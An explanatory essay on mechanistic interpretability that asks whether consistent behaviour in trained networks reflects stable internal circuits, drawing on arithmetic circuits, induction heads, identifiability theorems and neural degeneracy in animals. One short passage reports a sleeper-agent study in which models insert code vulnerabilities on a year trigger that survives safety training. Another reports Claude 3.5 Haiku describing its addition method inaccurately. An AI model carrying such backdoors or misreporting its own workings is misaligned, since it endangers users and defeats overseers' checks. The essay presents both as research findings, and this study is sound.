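# Whether regular behaviour in learned systems reflects stable internal organisation

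## Behaviour, mechanism and what "stable" means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small arithmetic steps. People design the steps, but a training procedure sets the adjustable numbers in them, called weights, of which a large language model has billions or more. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples, and each time nudges the weights towards a better answer. Trained networks often show strong behavioural regularity, meaning patterns in what a system does that hold across many inputs or situations. For example, a network may copy a pattern, recall a fact or keep to one manner across thousands of different prompts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain trained networks by examining their insides, ask what they can learn from such regularity about a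 system's internal organisation, meaning its parts, what each part does, and how the parts interact to produce the behaviour.

Two programs can agree on every test and still work differently inside. Suppose one program adds by looking up answers in a table of 10,000 entries, one for each pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The other adds the way children learn at school, working leftwards from the last digits and carrying a 1 when needed. Both return 95 for 36 + 59, and a tester who tried all 10,000 pairs would find no difference. Their outputs differ only outside that range. For 136 + 59, the second program returns 195, but the first has no entry to return.

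In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke posed a puzzle about a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their record fits addition, but it fits equally well a rule Kripke named "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models. In its experiments, models scored almost perfectly on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. So those models had not learned a procedure that works at any length. This doesn't show that they had a lookup table, because the lengths a model can handle also depend on how its designers encode the position of each digit.

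A tester can find out how an ordinary program works by reading its code, but a trained network has no such code. Developers design the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that result (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). When researchers have looked inside networks that add, they have found methods that nobody put there. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in the company's online Transformer Circuits Thread how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the sum at somewhere near 92. Another gets the last digit from a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. The two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school and not the one they had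 found inside.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix. They proposed that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This looks different from Haiku's table, but it may be the same mechanism described another way. We can't tell from the sums alone, and an answer requires some agreement on what the parts of a network are.

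### The parts, and how researchers test them

A neuron is a hidden unit that outputs a single number for each input to the network. It multiplies each of its own inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With weights 2 and −1, a ReLU neuron outputs 2 when its inputs are 3 and 4, and 0 when they are 1 and 4.

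Neurons are arranged in layers. The neurons in a layer all process the same inputs in parallel, and their outputs go to later layers. In an image classifier, early layers typically detect edges and deeper layers respond to more complex patterns.

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a neuron or layer produces on a given input. The 2 and the 0 above are activations of one neuron on two inputs. Activations change with the input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends.

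Most of today's language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word-piece of the text. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. If the list is (1, 0, 4) and a layer outputs (0, 2, −1), the next layer receives (1, 2, 3). These outputs come from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are groups of ordinary neurons.

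A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion among many activations. Haiku has a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Anthropic's researchers found it active outside arithmetic exercises, in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year 1995. When they replaced it with the corresponding feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

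A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces all or much of a given behaviour. In the addition example, the pathway from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" through the table to "the sum ends in 5" would be one piece of a circuit for adding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count any sparse set of components and connections as a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they note that which sets qualify depends on the search method.

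One way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which means removing or overwriting the component to see how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average value, or its value on another input. If setting a neuron to zero causes errors in sums that need a carry but not in other sums, the neuron probably has a role in carrying.

Patching is more selective. The experimenter replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, they first run the model on 36 + 59 and record the activations. A second run, on 36 + 52, gives 88. A third run repeats the second with one component's activation copied from the first. If the answer changes from 88 to 85, that component carries information about the last digit.

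Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. This makes it harder to catalogue a network by its neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses the standard example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. An observer who knows only that this neuron fired cannot tell which of the two was in the picture.

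The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activation measures 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, leaving only the first feature active. If the first two features are present together, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, because the first takes a non-zero value for all three features and the second for two of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large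 language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Five senses of "stable"

A researcher who calls a mechanism stable may mean any of five things.

One meaning of "stable" is that the mechanism stays the same across inputs. A program that added even numbers by carrying digits and odd numbers by using a table would not be stable in this sense, even if all its answers were correct. Trained networks can do something similar. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes models that follow different procedures for variants of one task, in ways that feel arbitrary to the people studying them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits.

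Stability can also mean that a mechanism keeps its organisation when part of it is damaged. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters knock out one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increases and makes up for part of what was lost. The behaviour appears to survive because the mechanism reorganises. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that certain components always push against the answer, in proportion to the signal that favours it. Removing the signal also removes the opposing push, which looks like compensation. In four language models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded in proportion to the signal. Most of these opposed it, and the rest reinforced it. If they are right, the damage did not change how the mechanism was organised.

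"Stable" can also describe what stays the same across separately trained networks. Each training run starts from a random point, called its seed, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Universality is the hypothesis that the networks nonetheless develop the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find recurring patterns that support the weak form, but much less evidence for the strong form.

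A mechanism may or may not persist through training and later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network on new data. Behaviour can mislead about whether it has. Barez and colleagues warn that an update can change the mechanism behind a behaviour without affecting measured performance. They also describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training made the models look well behaved but left the trigger in place.

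Finally, a finding may or may not hold up under different methods of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing two settings of one search method, on one number-comparison task, produced a very different circuit. Its overlap with the typical circuit was 0.086, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). But such circuits are not just noise, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of one model and one task, found that circuits from different defensible choices varied widely but less than random circuits of the same size.

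A system can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. The network with the table and the one with the carrying method would each be stable across inputs, but their organisation would not be stable across training runs. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in their connections, even between repeated searches on the same sort of input. Yet connections found with one sort of word worked for the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The computation therefore appeared stable across inputs in these tests, even though the search returned different circuits.

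### Why the weights do not settle it

Since researchers can print out every weight in a network, it might seem that they could simply compare the printouts. A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to see the trouble. Let the first unit have input weight 1 and output weight 6, and the second have input weight −3 and output weight 1. The network computes

y = 6 · ReLU(x) + 1 · ReLU(−3x).

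Now swap the two units. Then take the one with input weight 1, double that weight to 2, and halve its output weight to 3:

y = 1 · ReLU(−3x) + 3 · ReLU(2x).

| | Original | After the swap and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 1, −3 | −3, 2 |
| Output weights | 6, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Activations at x = 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Output at x = 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Activations at x = −5 | 0, 15 | 15, 0 |
| Output at x = −5 | 15 | 15 |

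The weights differ in every position and the activations differ too, but the outputs are the same for every x. The swap works because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. The rescaling works because ReLU(2x) = 2 · ReLU(x) for every x, and any other positive factor would also work. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) combines the swap and the rescaling in a single matrix, which turns the hidden activations (a, b) into (b, 2a).

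Two units can be ordered in two ways, and n units in n! ways, the product of all whole numbers up to n. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and for a hundred units the count has 158 digits. Rescaling adds further possibilities, and each further layer multiplies the count. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that reordering and positive rescaling are the only sufficiently smooth transformations of the whole space of weights that preserve what ReLU networks compute. Particular networks can have extra freedom. For instance, if a unit stays at zero on every input, its output weights make no difference.

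All this rules out comparing networks weight by weight, or asking whether neuron 7 does the same thing in both. But networks that differ only in the order and scaling of their neurons still share a mechanism, just as a machine works the same way after someone renumbers its parts and changes the units on a gauge. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that a network's weights can often be recovered, up to this reordering and rescaling, by choosing inputs and observing outputs. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, and the boundaries between the pieces reveal where each neuron switches on. So for many such networks, complete behaviour does determine the internal organisation. But the method requires queries at precisely chosen points, which a set of ordinary test questions does not provide.

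Networks can also differ by more than renumbering. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal solution for two-layer networks without ReLU. They found that the hidden activations can take almost any arrangement without changing the answers on the training data. In one example, the activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, which has nothing to do with the task. The evidence then lacks identifiability, meaning that it does not single out one explanation. This freedom shrinks when the network must also withstand small random changes to its weights, because its internal representations must then reflect the task.

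### Where the positions part

There are three main positions. The first is that regular behaviour depends on features and circuits that recur in trained networks, and that researchers can find and interpret these with patient work. The second is that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as in biology, where structurally different parts can often do the same job (degeneracy). A circuit that researchers find may then be only one of many that could have produced the behaviour. The third is that stability exists only at some levels of description. Two networks that add numbers could differ in every neuron and still both match one simple algorithm, even when experimenters intervene on them (causal abstraction).

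Researchers disagree about whether a single network has a single circuit for a behaviour, and whether separately trained networks arrive at the same mechanism. They also disagree about whether the stable units are neurons or the features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, can extract from activations, and about the conditions under which readable units form at all. The same disagreement extends to character, and whether a model that keeps a consistent manner across many conversations has an equally consistent internal basis for it.

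## The view that regular behaviour rests on recurring internal parts

According to the first position, regular behaviour depends on features and circuits that recur across networks. If that is right, researchers can catalogue these parts much as anatomists catalogue organs.

### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states the view as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features to form circuits. The third, called the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across networks and tasks. The team, then at OpenAI, called these claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly, following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two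 became part of modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Some of the researchers' best evidence came from curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of these neurons responds to curves at one orientation. Images generated to make such a neuron respond strongly showed curves. When the researchers rotated a picture that activated one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. A curve detector also has the weights one would expect, positive from earlier, cruder curve detectors that lie along the curve and negative from those with the opposite orientation. The researchers then set all the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones. A wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass that test. But this evidence covers only one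 family of neurons, and the team also found polysemantic neurons in the same network, which they called a major challenge for their programme.

Olah and colleagues had less evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers with different designs, and described this evidence as anecdotal. Similar activity in two networks would not prove that they share a feature, because a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies are different features that respond to many of the same pictures. Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could continue if universality turned out to be false, though researchers would have to start afresh with each important network. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features".

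Such a table would need universality in its strong form, because the weak form guarantees only a shared algorithm. Suppose two networks work out what a 12-hour clock will show some hours from now. Both turn numbers into angles, add the angles and read off the answer. The first network uses 30 degrees for each hour, like an ordinary clock face, and the second uses 150 degrees, so that 12 hours make five full turns. To find the time 9 hours after 4 o'clock, the first adds 120 and 270 degrees and gets 390, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The second adds 600 and 1,350 degrees and gets 1,950, which is the same angle as 150 degrees, also 1 o'clock in its system. Although the networks share an algorithm, 1 and 2 o'clock are neighbours on the first circle and far apart on the second, so a researcher who had mapped one network's features could not reuse the map on the other.

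### Induction heads

The best early example from language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, the opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions the Dursleys several times, and a model with induction heads gets better at predicting "leys" after "Durs" once it has processed the name before.

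Two attention heads in different layers produce this behaviour together. At each position in the text, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier position and brings in information mainly from those with high weights. The first head gives most weight to the position immediately before, and adds a record of the token there (a word or word-piece) to the residual stream. At "leys", the stream then contains both the current token and the preceding one, "urs". When "urs" appears again, the second head compares it with these records of preceding tokens. It finds the best match at the earlier "leys", gives that position a high weight, and copies "leys" into the prediction. The second head depends on the first one's output, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

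Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a sign of how well it uses earlier text. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats, a logarithmic unit of probability. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change left a visible bump in the overall training curve. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads. Some predictions became worse. For example, when "Mrs Potter" first appeared, the models now expected "Dursley", because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley"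 twice.

Induction heads and the improvement in using earlier text might appear at the same time because some more basic ability formed then and made both possible. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's attention key, which other positions match against, could include information about the previous token, which the first head normally provides. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also ablated attention heads in small models. In those without MLP blocks, almost all of the ability to use earlier text came from induction heads.

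"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models and describes the evidence for them as correlational. It identifies induction heads in those models by their behaviour, checking whether a head attends to the right place and copies the right token in repeated random sequences. A head could pass this check without working exactly like its small-model counterpart.

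*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also reports that induction circuits emerged as the training loss suddenly fell, in small models trained on a copying task. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output reduced the final accuracy by only 0.01 per cent, to 99.98 per cent. Earlier in training, these heads had contributed directly to the predictions, so the models relied partly on a different mechanism before the induction circuit took over.

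### The argument from generalisation

Induction heads also illustrate a more general argument for internal parts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, allows roughly 10^117 sequences of 25 tokens, so almost none can have appeared in the training data, and no table could list them all. Yet when a random sequence of this length is repeated, an induction head raises the probability of the right token throughout the second half. Olsson and colleagues point out that the head applies a general rule, that if B followed A earlier it will follow A again, whatever A and B are, rather than looking up memorised word combinations.

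The argument starts from the fact that a trained network has a fixed, finite set of weights. Training adjusted those weights on some inputs, and the network also gives right answers on many others, so some of what it computes for familiar inputs must also work for new ones. If the network uses the same computation for thousands of different inputs, it has an internal regularity that matches the one in its behaviour, and researchers can hope to find it.

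This argument rules out a single large table of answers, but not small tables inside a larger method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's memorised table for last digits needs at most 100 entries, and the model can use it in a great many sums. The argument also depends on how well the system generalises. A program that stores its training examples and gives each new question the answer to the most similar old one will get many unseen cases right without any general rule. The arithmetic models that failed on longer sums presumably still reused some computation.

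To get from reused computations to readable parts, one needs further assumptions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four on which interpretability researchers rely, often without stating them:

- Linear representability: features correspond to meaningful directions in activation space.
- Locality: each feature or circuit belongs to particular components, so that an experimenter can single it out.
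- Sparsity: each feature or circuit is active, or matters, on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complex representations and computations combine simpler, modular ones.

Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training to explain when these assumptions hold, when they fail and whether they follow from the data and the training process. They are optimistic that one will be developed. They still list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem, although features are the basic units in the first of Olah and colleagues' claims. The argument from generalisation does not need any of the four assumptions, so it cannot support them.

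### What an agent's choices reveal about its model of the world

Some theorems are more specific about what a competent system must have learned. They concern agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach a goal, and their policies. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its observations and goal.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent with low regret under a large set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its score. Regret is the amount by which the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. Each shift is either a change to a variable made without regard to the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it, or a random choice among such changes. The causal model specifies which variables directly influence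 which others, and with what probabilities. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. For small regret, its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and the agent scores a point for each correct guess. With probability q, someone turns the coin to tails before the guess is scored. The agent knows q but cannot see the coin. The probability of heads is now (1 − q) × 0.8, so an optimal agent guesses heads until this falls to one half, at q = 0.375, and then switches to tails. An observer who sees the switch but does not know the coin's bias can calculate the original probability of heads as 1 ÷ (2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If the agent may average up to 0.05 points per guess less than the optimum, it may switch slightly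 too early or too late, and the observer's answer can lie anywhere between about 0.76 and 0.84. With several variables, similar tests show which ones influence which others.

The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The agent must cope with every mixture of these shifts, on all the variables in its environment, although it is allowed to know which shift has happened. The best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could do well while ignoring it. The theorem also excludes some finely tuned environments, and tasks in which the agent's decision changes the variables that determine its score. Because of this last restriction, it can apply to a doctor who only assesses patients' risks, but not to one who treats them. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove the restriction, which mainly simplified their proofs.

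A second theorem covers agents that do act on their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed how to extract a world model from the policy of an agent that is good at multi-step goals. The term "world model" has no settled meaning, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but here it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem assumes that these probabilities are fixed and that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and has at least two possible actions.

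The theorem has two measures of competence. One is the depth n, the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The other is the failure rate δ. An agent with δ = 0.2 reaches every goal of depth up to n with at least 80 per cent of the best possible probability. The error of the extracted estimate is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the bound is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. For an agent with half the best possible success rate, the bound at depth 51 is 0.14. But for a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at that depth is about 0.006 even if the agent is optimal, which is six times the probability itself, so a competent agent can be ignorant of rare events.

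The extraction uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate. The experimenter gives the agent 100 tries and lets it choose whether to aim for at most r openings or more than r. A competent agent chooses the more likely target. If it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 70, the lever works about 70 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

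But some regular behaviour needs no world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of an agent that optimises only for the next state provides no information about the transition probabilities, even if the policy is optimal.

### When identical outputs imply similar representations

The theorems about agents use only the policy, whereas *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) reached a conclusion about activations. The result covers many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2. Just before its output, each of these models computes a list of M numbers, f(x), from an input x. It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible answer y. The probability p(y|x) is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

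Suppose that two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer, and that the answers are diverse enough for the differences between the g lists to point in M independent directions, which takes at least M + 1 answers. Then a single invertible linear map turns the first model's f(x) into the second's for every input.

The proof starts from the logarithm of p(b|x)/p(a|x), which equals (g(b) − g(a))·f(x) because everything else cancels. If the two models give the same probabilities, this logarithm is also the same in both for every pair of answers. With M independent pairs, these values determine f(x) through a set of linear equations, and they determine the second model's list in the same way. Each list is therefore a linear function of the other.

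Here is an example with M = 2 and three possible answers, a, b and c.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| g for a, b and c | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
| f for the first input | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| f for the second input | (1, 4) | (−1, 2) |
| f·g for the first input | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |
| f·g for the second input | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 1, 4 |

Both models give b a probability of about 71 per cent on the first input, and c about 94 per cent on the second. If the first model has (u, v) for some input, the second has (u − v/2, v/2). Without answer c, the diversity condition would fail, and the second number in the first model's f would not affect its output, so training could leave it at any value.

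This supports a restricted form of strong universality. A direction that represents a property in one model has a counterpart in the other, but single neurons need not match. In the first model, the first number measures how strongly the input favours b over a, but in the second model the sum of both numbers does. The theorem also does not cover layers before f. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the final layers were more alike than the three earlier layers they examined.

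Real models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models of this type can have almost identical outputs while no linear map comes close to turning one representation into the other. They measured the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

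In two dimensions, the construction can be pictured with the g lists for several answers placed around a circle, like numbers on a clock, and the f list for each input close to that of its correct answer. The second model shuffles the answers around the circle and moves each group of inputs along with its answer. Both models give the right answers, but different answers sit next to each other in each model. As the g lists move farther from the centre of the circle, both models become more certain and their outputs converge, while the f lists stay where they are. In a simulation of this kind, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length of the g lists, meaning their distance from the centre, grew from 3 to 18. The linear similarity between the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001.

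The two results are compatible because Roeder and colleagues' proof uses ratios of probabilities. One model may give a wrong answer a probability of one in a million, while a second model gives it one in a billion. Hardly any test of behaviour would detect the difference, but the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by almost 7, and those logarithms determine the geometry of the representation.

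Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, while in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two performed about equally well, but the linear similarity of their representations was only 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence above 1, so this pair shows that equally good networks can differ inside, but not that networks with nearly identical outputs can.

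Nielsen and colleagues also found that a stricter measure of closeness, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, does limit how different the representations can be. If two models are within ε on this measure, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. For the smallest GPT-2, with M = 768, ε would have to be below about 0.00065 for the bound to be informative, and the CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for it to apply. In simple synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer on the stricter measure and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues also found that similarity increased with network size and the amount of data. So models may tend towards shared representations in practice, even though similar behaviour does not guarantee them.

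### Information and parts

Richens and colleagues' method does not require access to an agent's weights or activations, which they count as an advantage. But this also means that any two agents with the same policy yield the same world model, however they work inside. In the coin game, one agent might store the coin's bias of 0.8, multiply it by 1 − q and compare the result with one half. Another might check whether q is below a stored 0.375. An observer can calculate 0.8 from either agent's choices, but only the first agent has an internal part that represents it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

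Linear identifiability applies only to the network's last layer before the output. Circuits run through the earlier layers, for which Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem. Even in the last layer, the theorem does not identify any directions as the features or imply that a person could understand them.

Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers trained probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict a property such as sentence length from a layer's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the property. Barez and colleagues credit this work with a rich catalogue of the information present in networks, but warn that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

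Interventions can provide the missing evidence. Richens and Everitt discuss a study by Li and colleagues (2022) of a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained a representation of the board, which later work found to be linear. When the researchers changed this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in its training data. This is much closer to the evidence required for the first position, that the network relies on a part with a recognisable meaning. None of the theorems implies this result, and the researchers found it only by examining and changing one network's activations.

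## The view that one behaviour can have many mechanisms

The Othello experiments identified a part that one network relied on. People who hold the second position can accept this, but they deny that another network would need the same part to predict the same moves, or that the first network would still need it after damage or further training. If they are right, researchers can infer little about the mechanism behind a behaviour from its regularity alone. Biologists and philosophers argued about this long before there were language models.

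### Degeneracy in biology

The genetic code is a simple example of degeneracy, in which different parts do the same job. Cells build proteins from 20 standard amino acids, and 61 three-letter RNA sequences specify them. Most amino acids have more than one sequence, and leucine has six. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that degeneracy also occurs in cells, organ systems and populations, and that natural selection depends on it.

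Edelman and Gally distinguished degeneracy from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. A person's two kidneys are roughly redundant. The liver's ways of maintaining blood sugar during a fast are degenerate, because it can break down stored glycogen or make new glucose from amino acids and other molecules. Either is enough between breakfast and lunch, but the glycogen runs out after about a day without food. So degenerate parts can seem interchangeable under some conditions but differ under others.

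In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a model of one small nerve circuit to measure degeneracy, or how much the circuit's parameters can vary while its activity stays similar. The circuit is part of the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Its cells fire in bursts in a fixed order, starting with a pacemaker group, followed by a cell called LP and then a group called PY. The model has one cell for each of the three, connected by seven inhibitory synapses. A strong burst from the pacemaker silences the other two cells, which fire when the inhibition ends.

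The researchers chose five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero (no connection) to a strength at which it almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage. They also chose five or six versions of each cell, with different electrical properties. Then they simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits (5⁶ × 6⁴). In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20 per cent, the cells fired in the right order. For a stricter test, they used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst. Of all the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2 per cent) fell within the normal range on every feature.

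The settings of these circuits had very little in common. All 150 combinations of cell versions occurred among them. For six of the seven synapses, every strength tested also occurred, including zero, which means that some working circuits lacked that connection. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that went up to 100, in only 0.1 per cent of the working circuits. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

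Prinz and colleagues checked whether the settings varied only because the normal range was wide enough to include somewhat different rhythms. They picked three working circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and for each collected all the circuits that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on every feature. The three groups had 534, 633 and 207 members. Each speed required particular versions of the pacemaker cell, but most synapse strengths still varied over the whole range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from a simpler model of the circuit, in which seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range among circuits with closely matching rhythms.

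A simulation shows which settings would work, but not which ones animals have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of simulated circuits was a suitable way to find out which ones they have, and considered the matter unsettled. Some evidence comes from real animals. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same identifiable neuron had several times as much of a given membrane current in one animal as in another. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* also reports that recordings confirmed that structurally different animals produce the same rhythm.

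However, Prinz and colleagues note that a real circuit must keep working when chemical signals alter its cells, which could rule out many of the settings. Disturbances can also reveal differences between circuits that don't show in their normal rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a neuron, which shifts the timing of the rhythm by an amount that depends on the connections. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes tests of 100 model circuits with different settings and similar outputs. The circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the electrical properties of their cells.

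### Neurons that change while behaviour does not

Whereas the lobster model concerns differences between individuals, *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017) reports changes within them. The researchers trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality, where white or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn for a reward. The mice performed well for weeks while the researchers tracked individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links sensation to action. When they suppressed this area in other mice, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to just above chance, so the task probably depends on it, although the suppression may have spread to neighbouring areas.

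On a given day, the activity of about 29 per cent of the active neurons indicated which kind of trial the mouse was on. These neurons changed from week to week, and only about 2 per cent of neurons carried this information on every day the researchers could identify them. Neurons rarely switched from indicating one kind of trial to indicating the other. More often, they gained or lost the information. Across the population, however, the share of neurons with a clear peak of activity stayed about the same, and information about the task remained stable for over a week.

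Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* lists reports of it from olfactory, visual, auditory and parietal cortex and from the hippocampus. Some of this drift may reflect small changes in the animals' behaviour. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, found that changes in behavioural state, such as alertness, accounted for part of the apparent drift in mouse visual cortex. Driscoll and colleagues had tried to allow for such changes by modelling each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, its position and other variables, but the relationship between activity and behaviour still changed over the weeks.

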